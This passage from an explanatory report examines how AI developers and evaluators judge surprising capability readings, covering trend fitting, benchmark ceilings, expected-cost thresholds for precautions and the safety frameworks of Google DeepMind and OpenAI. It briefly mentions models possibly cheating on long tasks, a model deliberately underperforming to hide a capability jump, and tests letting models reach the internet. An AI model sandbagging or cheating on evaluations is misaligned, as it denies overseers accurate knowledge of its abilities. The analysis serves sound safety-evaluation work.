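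The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis provided somewhat more independent evidence, though it had tested Sol before release in support of OpenAI. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave Sol 59 on a broad index of ability, one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects scores, ranked Sol second of 38 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Both results suggest that Sol is near the front of the field rather than far ahead of it.

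One result that fits less well is Sol's score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 53.6, 13.1 points more than Claude Fable 5. Long tasks are closer to AI research than mathematics problems are, but METR's own measurement also broke down on them. The lead could reflect a real strength that broad indices average away, or part of it could come from cheating. An outside evaluator could investigate by running both models on the long tasks in its own harness and reading the transcripts of Sol's successes.

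METR's conclusion about the Critical level is probably still right. Rough evidence can be enough to rule out such a demanding level, and even a 13-point lead on professional tasks is far from automating AI research. The same evidence would support a claim that Sol was just below a lower threshold much less strongly.

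## How can a real jump be told from a bad reading?

METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. The trend is a good guide while progress stays steady, but relying on it makes evaluators more likely to dismiss a real jump. When a new model scores well above the trend, evaluators have to weigh the trend against the test result.

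Evaluators also have to distinguish the claim that the new model is unusually capable for its release date from the claim that progress has permanently sped up. A single high reading can support the first claim, but only later models can settle the second.

### Weighing the reading against the trend

Bayes' rule determines how much a reading should change a belief. Evaluators start with the odds that a new model has jumped and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the reading if the model has jumped divided by its chance if the model hasn't.

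Suppose 5 per cent of new models make a real jump, so the odds of a jump are 1 to 19. If the reading is eight times as likely with a jump as without one, the odds rise to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 per cent. A second, independent reading of the same strength raises the odds to 64 to 19, or about 77 per cent.

| Share of models that really jump | Probability after one such reading | After two independent ones |
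| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Evaluators rarely know the figure in the first column. A developer's trend line may rest on only eight models, and even if none of them jumped, that is consistent with a jump rate of up to 31 per cent. The 5 per cent is therefore a judgement, and evaluators should check whether a different figure would change their conclusion.

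The figures in the last column are correct only if the two tests don't share faults. In the earlier two-test example, half of the false passes came from a shared fault. With those pass rates, the second reading would raise the probability only from 30 per cent to about 39 per cent.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Anthropic had to judge such a departure in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models. To compare models evaluated on different tests, Anthropic adapted an index built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic calls its version the AECI.

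The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its usual form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and *a* how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because both quantities lie on one scale, evaluators can estimate a model's capability from whichever benchmarks it has taken.

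The method becomes less precise when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. If the benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2, a model at 150 scores 50 per cent, one at 160 scores 88 and one at 170 scores 98. Going from 160 to 170 adds only ten percentage points, a gain that a few errors in the answer key could hide. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks had difficulties below Mythos Preview's capability level, so the estimate for the model had wide error bars.

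Anthropic's data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks linked the two sources, so Anthropic warns against comparing its values with Epoch AI's.

### Why one jump gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.3

Anthropic looked for acceleration by keeping only the models that advanced its own frontier and fitting a line with two straight pieces to their scores over time. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the ratio of recent to past progress. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

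A single jump can produce most of that range. A discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7. The card gives a slope of 13.6 points a year for the eight models up to Opus 4.6 and places Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

If the breakpoint comes two months before the new model, the old trend would have added 2.3 points in that time. The model gained 5.8 points more than that, so the ratio is 3.6. If the breakpoint comes eight months before the model, the trend accounts for 9.1 points and the ratio is 1.6. (These dates are examples, not Anthropic's breakpoints.) The model and its distance above the old trend line are the same in both cases. A ratio of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that progress became four times faster in any lasting sense. The distance above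 the old line, in points or months, is a steadier measure because it doesn't depend on a breakpoint.

### Is the bend in the benchmarks or in the model?

Anthropic tested the bend in three ways. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and took its error bars from the spread of the results. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the bend depended on them. Finally, it refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it was released, in which case Mythos Preview would not be unusual.

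The 80 per cent samples probably make the error bars too narrow, because any two of them share most of their benchmarks. A simple average would vary only half as much across these samples as across new sets of benchmarks. The size of the error greatly affects the Bayesian calculation. The width of Anthropic's interval for a later model, Mythos 5.1, implies a standard error of about 2.8 points. With that error, the 5.8-point reading is about 8.5 times as likely if there was a six-point jump as if there was none. With twice that error, it is only 1.7 times as likely. If the probability of a jump was 5 per cent before the reading, it would rise to about 31 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second.

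Removing benchmark families is a better test of whether one kind of task causes the bend, but it can't make up for tasks that nobody has built. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable when it removed data, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. It describes how it did the refits at past dates but gives no figures for them, so readers can't tell how unusual the bend was.

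An outside tester took a separate reading with an unpublished machine-learning task. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the task's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The answers are very unlikely to have leaked, and the result may understate the model's ability because the tester limited its time. However, this is only one task, and its feedback is unusually clear and fast.

### Did AI cause the jump?

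A real jump would be more worrying if AI had done the research behind it, since each model could then speed up work on the next. Anthropic gave four reasons to think this had not happened.

| Anthropic's reason | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- |
| Staff said in interviews that human research produced the gains, without significant help from AI | very little, because the details are confidential |
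| Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models | the logic |
| Staff reported about fourfold productivity, which Anthropic estimates gives less than twice the progress | the arithmetic, but not the survey or the main assumption |
| Early claims of major research contributions by the model shrank on inspection | nothing about individual cases |

The interviews are the most direct evidence but, as Anthropic acknowledges, the hardest to substantiate in public. Some external reviewers received more detail. The argument about timing is sound, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as a cause of the bend that led up to it. Earlier models could still have contributed.

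Outsiders can partly reconstruct the productivity argument. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold, about ten times the fourfold gain observed. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. With a power of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. The 0.19 figure is plausible because research also needs computing power, which faster staff don't create, but the conclusion depends on that figure. METR later said it suspected the fourfold reports were too high, which would strengthen Anthropic's case.

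Anthropic followed up only positive claims about the model's contributions, and it admits that this biases the result. Contributions that nobody noticed were never inspected, so their estimated size could not be revised upward.

Anthropic also reasons that if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. But AI might be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the total unchanged. Anthropic comes close to describing this in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1. It calls its use of recent models a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but sees no clear sign of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate.

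### What later models showed

One high point can't distinguish a step up from a steeper line. The models that followed provided better evidence.

| Model | Position relative to the line before Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.0 point above, within the error |
| Opus 4.8 | on the line |
| Opus 5 | above the line |
| Mythos 5.1 | above the line, by a margin like that of other recent Mythos models |

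In July, Anthropic noted that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the line. The company saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". By September, it thought Mythos Preview had shifted the whole line upwards once, without permanently speeding up progress.

That reading fits the figures. If the pace had doubled in April, the margin above the old line would have grown by more than five points by September, roughly doubling. Anthropic instead reports a similar margin, without giving a number. The comparison is rough because index estimates change when Anthropic adds data. Between the July and September cards, its estimate for Opus 5 fell from 162.1 to 160.7 and its estimate for Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.5. Those shifts are a quarter to a third of the original jump.

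In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the jump to Mythos Preview's larger size. This would explain why Opus 4.7, from a different class of model, fell back to the line. The explanation fits Opus 5 less well, since that model came close to the Mythos models.

An overall index can also miss a jump in one skill. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found it markedly better than Anthropic's recent public models at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR also saw signs of an above-trend gain in some research skills, though the model was still below expert level at open-ended research. METR thought the model's training might have targeted tasks like the speed test, which would make the gain real but narrower than it looked.

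### A second trend and a second developer

The UK AI Security Institute tracks its own trend for cyber tasks by estimating the length of task, measured in experts' time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends.

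The revision of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months shows how much an apparent jump depends on the trend line used. Starting from 16 minutes, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the slower trend predicts 45 minutes a year later and the faster one predicts 94. A reading of 90 minutes at that point would look like a large jump against the slower trend but ordinary against the faster one.

The institute checked whether any single model determined its trend before Mythos Preview by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. One odd model in the baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the new results, although the fit uses few models.

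GPT-5.5's result makes a fault specific to one model much less likely, because GPT-5.5 comes from a different developer than Mythos Preview. Training data that happened to contain answers, or a harness that happened to suit Mythos Preview, would probably not have raised both models' scores. The result does little to rule out a fault in the test, because both models faced the same tasks in the same simple harness, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

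Evidence from different tasks helps show whether a jump is real. The institute calculated from METR's software results that the 80 per cent time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4.0 months. So METR's data support the fast trend but show little of the jump above it. Either the jump was larger in cyber than in software, or METR's tasks were too short to show it.

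Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It puts the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Neither interval includes zero, so on this index both models were ahead of the trend.

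This confirmation is only partly independent, because the index includes the institute's hacking challenges and simulated networks. But Mythos Preview also made large gains on two newer tests that other groups built, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. A fault in the institute's tests is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

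The index also resolved a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and those two models really were close. Others had used the April version, but on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was more cautious about claiming a jump in Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws than in its ability to exploit them. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In the heavily audited curl library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

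### When the model is beyond the test's range

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" in METR's tests. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview because it doesn't give precise estimates beyond that point. The figure isn't a guaranteed minimum, since the uncertainty interval extends well below it. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so the reading alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was better.

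The problem lies in how little the longest tasks can distinguish. With a curve like that of Opus 4.6, the expected results on five 20-hour tasks would be:

| True 50% time horizon | Chance of success on a 20-hour task | Tasks solved out of five, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | 47% | 2.3 |
| 30 hours | 56% | 2.8 |
| 100 hours | 72% | 3.6 |

A sixfold difference in the horizon corresponds to little more than one additional solved task. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had extrapolated a horizon of 87 hours from the jump in Anthropic's index. That estimate is outside METR's interval, but METR tested an early version of the model and had no tasks long enough to measure a horizon that long well.

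Near the end of the range, a mistake in the analysis can also look like a jump. In early 2026, METR discovered that its fitting method had made every model's curve slightly too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed earlier ones less, so the mistake had made progress look faster than it was. Errors in the estimated task lengths may have a similar effect. A rough correction for them would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out any figure from zero to 60 per cent.

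One partial remedy is to use data from other models. METR predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better when it gave every model's curve the same slope than when it gave each curve its own. But a shared slope can't show whether a new model behaves differently on tasks longer than any in the set.

The AI Security Institute keeps its measurements within range by limiting the tokens a model can use. Without the limit, success rates are too high to estimate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. The limit also lowers the scores of recent models more than those of older ones, because recent models gain more from extra tokens, so the series may understate how fast ability has grown.

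Longer and harder tasks are the better solution. Until evaluators have them, they can tell that a model is at or beyond the test's limit, but not how far beyond. METR thinks its current tasks could still show that a model was much more capable than the public state of the art, which would be enough to raise an alarm but not to plot a trend.

### Does trusting the trend delay the alarm?

Evaluators who start by assuming that the trend probably holds are slower to recognise a real jump. If they think only 1 per cent of models jump, two independent readings of the strength used above leave the probability of a real jump below half, so they need a third. METR's time horizon evaluation alone takes at least one to two weeks. Waiting for later models takes much longer. Anthropic took about five months to conclude that the line had shifted once.

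The objection is strongest for automated AI research, where the threshold concerns a dramatic acceleration and evaluators must decide whether the old trend still holds. If they treat that trend as strong evidence against acceleration, they have assumed much of their answer. They can also redraw the trend line after each surprise. Mythos 5.1 looks ordinary next to Mythos Preview, but it is well above the line Anthropic drew before April.

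These are good reasons not to use the trend to decide whether a jump is real, but evaluators can still use it to decide how much checking a reading needs. A 30 per cent probability of a real jump doesn't justify announcing or dismissing one, but it is a strong reason to run more tests. If missing a jump would be twenty times as bad as running a check that would reveal it, the check is worthwhile at any probability above 5 per cent. If missing it would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

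Readings that fit the trend still need a basic review, because a broken tool or a model that deliberately underperforms can hide a real jump.

The trend also doesn't change what a model has already done. If the newer Mythos Preview's runs on "Cooling Tower" were clean, it could carry out that attack, no matter how fast earlier models had been improving.

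## What should be done about safety while a reading is unexplained?

It can take weeks or months to find out whether a reading is real. Meanwhile, the developer has to decide whether to keep training the model, who may use it and how closely to watch it. Evaluators may think the model is probably harmless and still have good reason to treat it as dangerous, because missing a real danger could do much more harm than taking unnecessary precautions.

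### When precautions are worth their cost

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability. If the developer takes precautions and the model lacks the capability, the false alarm costs F. If the developer takes none and the model has it, the loss is M. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F with precautions and p × M without them, so precautions are the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

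M, the harm of missing the capability, is the harm that the precautions would prevent, averaged over all outcomes, including those in which nobody misuses the model. If M is fifty times the harm of a false alarm, the mark is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If the precautions would stop only half the harm, M halves and the mark rises to about 4 per cent.

When the mark is as low as 2 per cent, the developer needs evidence that the capability is absent, not just a lack of proof that it is present. The surprising score in the earlier example left a 30 per cent probability of a real jump, which is far above the mark. Even if the model fails a test, the probability may still be too high. In the earlier example of two tests, evaluators start at 10 per cent, and one failure would lower that only to 2.4 per cent. A second, independent failure would lower it to 0.5 per cent.

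Developers can also choose between measures of very different cost, and each one has its own mark. The figures here are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Further harm prevented if it is real | Worth taking above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Access for selected users only | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| No release for several months | 50 | 100 | 33% |

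A slight suspicion therefore justifies closer monitoring long before it justifies holding a model back.

### How uncertain the costs are

Nobody knows M well. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model with the conflicting cyber scores, calls estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain". The company uses these estimates mainly to decide which scenarios to examine first, and it doesn't try to quantify the harm from automated AI research. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise says that thresholds defined by the likelihood and severity of harm measure risk directly but are hard to apply reliably.

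The mark moves a lot with the ratio of the two costs:

| M as a multiple of F | Take precautions above |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Uncertainty about M is not a reason to wait, because it usually lowers the mark. If M is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times F, its average is 505 times F, mostly because of the higher value, and the mark is 0.2 per cent. Uncertainty about F has the opposite effect. If M is 50 units and F is equally likely to be 1 or 10, the mark is about 10 per cent.

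F is easier to observe, though it includes more than lost revenue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitors, and reports "great cost and delays" to research from stricter security. Precautions can also do harm. If defenders can't use a model that finds software flaws, some flaws will stay open longer. This concern matters most for cyber capabilities, where attackers and defenders use the same skill, and is weaker for help with biological weapons.

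These figures are too rough for the formula to give an exact threshold, but it can still help identify a bad decision. A developer who ignores a 20 per cent probability of a catastrophic capability is in effect claiming that M is less than four times F.

### Google's two stages

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) divides the response into two stages. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. This threshold may draw on test scores, expert opinion and other information. A model that reaches the alert threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.

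Google then assesses how close the model is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and others limit what the model will do for its users. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold, presumably by raising it. Google can also adjust the threshold when fast progress has made the gap between it and the critical level too small.

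The faster models improve, the further the alert threshold has to be below the critical level. If scores rise by two points a month and full assessments are six months apart, the gap has to be at least 12 points. Allowing for one jump worth five months of progress, roughly what Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview, increases it to 22 points.

Google also applies a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly. This is the expected-cost rule, except that the framework gives no probability at which Google considers a level ruled out. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

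### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google faced such a case with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that tests several hypotheses in parallel. The model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google ran its full set of evaluations on it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, the new model beat the next best earlier model on all the multiple-choice benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge. It often gave more detailed answers to open questions, and in some fields experts found potentially actionable answers.

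Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that more study was needed to decide whether it had also reached the critical level. Google released the model with extra safeguards, including blocking dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and closing abusive accounts. Its security for the model's weights already met the standard it had set for the critical level.

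By November, Google had decided that Deep Think did not reach the critical level. The overview in its Gemini 3 Pro report credits "subsequent analysis" and gives no figures. Google had also changed its definition of the level in the meantime:

| Date | Definition of the critical level, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| August 2025 | the model significantly helps an actor with few resources to use scientific protocols, which substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties |
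| November 2025 | the model helps actors with low to medium resources in set scenarios, which leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Gemini 3 Pro didn't even reach the alert threshold under the revised framework, although it did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. Its results on a set of virology questions didn't change significantly. Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. Google's other evidence gives this claim some support, because experts who probed the model found that it mostly saved time and that its answers outside the nuclear field lacked the detail an attacker would need.

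Readers can't separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of a new definition in Google's account. Reporting Deep Think's result under both definitions would have shown the difference. Google kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro even though it changed the threshold.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and distinguishes two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a High system before deploying it. A Critical system also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules also call for halting further development until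 the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI has applied these levels without being sure that a model had reached them. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software, as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. A mistaken High classification causes fairly little disruption because OpenAI can still release the model with safeguards, but a mistaken Critical classification can hold up development itself.

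OpenAI faced that more expensive decision with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The company published no scores. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news the same day.

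| Date in 2026 | Status of Astra | Restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks the new security controls and monitors all its use as an agent |
| 18 August | unresolved | a significant number of Astra workloads remain paused, and OpenAI's largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | unresolved | OpenAI restarts the large training run under new requirements |
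| 1 September | Critical | only selected testers are to get the advanced cyber capabilities at first |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI releases the model with safeguards |

OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was responding to both the Astra reading and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, so the dates aren't enough to work out how much delay the Astra reading alone caused.

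### What settled the question about Astra

A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence available by 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench test. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen material from the test in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text. During the test it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

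Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. It used the operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The perfect score was the weakest part of this evidence, because ExploitBench measures work on known flaws, while the Critical level requires unknown ones. Even 20 fresh cases are also a small set. The unknown flaws are much stronger evidence because a model can't have memorised them. Whether they meet the definition is still partly a judgement, since the definition requires "many" systems and the published examples cover few. The definition also excludes human intervention, but OpenAI describes the assessments as expert-led without saying how much the experts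 helped. Treating the model as Critical was still reasonable, because even a small probability that it meets the definition justifies precautions before there is proof on many more systems.

OpenAI kept the precaution in place for 25 days, then replaced it with a firm classification and released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A Critical classification therefore restricts how a developer builds and releases a model, but doesn't prevent its release. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical cyber threshold, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Help Net Security reports that the model keeps the protections built for Astra and costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra.

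By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Google also still uses the "cannot rule out" category. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the safety assessment for that model, released in autumn 2026, could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds.

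### What the law requires of an evaluation

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code's requirements into a model policy, though METR warns that the draft may not fully follow the code. The draft requires evaluations to meet three scientific standards, each relevant to anomalous readings.

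| Standard | What it means for an anomalous reading |
| --- | --- |
| Internal validity | evaluators have excluded faults in the test, such as a broken grader |
| External validity | the result tells them something about the model outside the test |
| Reproducibility | other people can repeat the test and get a similar result |

The draft also calls for strong elicitation and for safety margins that reflect uncertainty. One of its examples is a cyber threshold set at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. If the measured length could be wrong by a factor of two, the developer would have to act at a measured four hours to cover the error.

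None of these standards includes a rule for anomalous results. METR's draft comes closest, because it calls for extra testing when a model shows new capabilities on benchmarks. If the lighter tests reveal a material change in capability, the developer has to repeat its full risk assessment. That would require a developer to follow up a surprisingly high score but not a surprisingly low one. Google's framework has no such rule either. It doesn't say how many reruns an odd result requires, who may discard it or what happens if nobody can explain it.

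California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they build recognised standards into their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the EU code and the California law. Since there's no recognised standard for anomalous readings yet, a developer can comply with this kind of disclosure law without having a rule for them.

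OpenAI has a default for a related problem, alarms about a model's behaviour during work. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule doesn't apply to test scores, but it sets a time limit and a fixed consequence for an unexplained alarm, and the evaluation policies set neither.

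### Developers judge their own readings

A developer that decides whether a reading is real also decides whether to delay its own product. Under the expected-cost rule, this matters even if everyone involved is honest, because the developer bears most of F while other people bear most of M. Suppose M is fifty times F, and the developer bears all of F but only a tenth of M. The developer's threshold is then 1/6, or 17 per cent, while society's is 2 per cent. If the probability that the reading is real lies between the two, the developer has a reason to go ahead when it shouldn't.

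*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, finds little in Google's policy to counter this. The policy doesn't state when outside experts will take part, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The analysis still considers the new version an improvement overall. OpenAI names its reviewers, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but both belong to the OpenAI organisation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, argues that the policy is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

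In reply, developers can point out that they have the best access to the model and its training, and that they have made decisions that went against their own interests. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical before it had to, and Google told the public that it couldn't yet classify Deep Think. These cases show that developers sometimes report unwelcome readings, but not how often they explain such readings away, because outsiders don't hear about those. An alarming announcement may also serve as advertising, as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in may have.

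A developer's choice of comparison can also affect how a result looks. thezvi complains that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon compares the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins.

### Thresholds that move

Google can update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, which could make the alerts useless if it raises the threshold every time. But if the threshold could never change, every new model might set off the alert, and staff who kept investigating false alarms would take the next one less seriously.

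Google sets two conditions: the risk must be acceptable, and the capability must still be far from the critical level. This is better than full discretion, but Google itself judges whether both are met. A developer could make threshold changes easier to trust by applying the old threshold to the model that reached it and the new one only to later models. It could also publish results under both thresholds for a while, as METR did with its alternative ways of calculating time horizons.

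### Precautions with no end date

Once safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether the model needs them. The model is on sale, the safeguards satisfy the policy, and a thorough investigation could bring bad news. The reading may then stay unexplained until a newer model makes it irrelevant.

Safeguards are a poor substitute for explaining the reading, because they don't stop everything. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind those refusals, but how strong all the layers need to be depends on what the model can do.

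Unnecessary safeguards also cost money for as long as they last. Suppose they cost $1 million a month and there is a 90 per cent chance that the model lacks the capability. A conclusive test that let the developer drop them a year earlier if the model lacks it would save $10.8 million on average. Safeguards can hinder users too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

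A developer can avoid leaving restrictions in place indefinitely if, on the day it imposes them, it names the tests that would settle the question, the person responsible and a date for the decision. If the date passes without an answer, the restrictions should stay, because otherwise the developer could end them by doing nothing.

### Too little time to check

A careful check may not fit between the end of training and the planned release. Suppose a flagged task needs 30 fresh runs of ten hours each, and the evaluators can do four at a time. The runs alone would take more than three days, and reading the transcripts, fixing any loopholes and starting again if needed would add to that.

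Developers can start testing before a model is finished. Google tests several versions of a model during development, and the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro worked on an earlier version. This saves time, but the final version may differ from the one they tested. A developer can also release the model to a small group while testing continues. Google's framework allows such low-risk releases before a full assessment if its reviewers accept the remaining risk.

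The most important choice is how to treat a reading that is still unexplained when time runs out. If it counts as harmless until someone proves otherwise, a tight schedule makes release more likely. Counting it as real instead gives the developer a reason to allow more time.

### What outside evaluators can correct

Outside evaluators can repeat a surprising test with their own harness, read the transcripts without knowing which answer the developer hopes for, and build tasks that the developer has never seen. These checks help guard against chance, faults in the setup and some wishful thinking. Under METR's draft, evaluators testing for serious risks get access to the most capable versions of a model, including ones with minimal safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning. With less access, a low score may reflect only the safeguards.

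Outside testers can't correct for information they never receive, so they have to rely on the developer's word about the training data, earlier versions and which internal results it left out. METR, for example, relied on written assurances from OpenAI. Google reviews its outside testers' findings partly to see whether they agree with its own, but its framework doesn't specify what follows if they don't.

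Testing by outside organisations also becomes more dangerous as models improve. In August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to the organisations that would test Astra. These controls were needed because misconfigured outside tests had already let other models reach the internet.

Better measurement also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two evaluators may agree that there is a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous capability and still disagree about release, because one thinks M is ten times F and the other thinks it's a hundred times F. Outside evaluators can make that estimate of the chance more reliable, but under the policies that Google and OpenAI have published, the developer still decides what to do about it.
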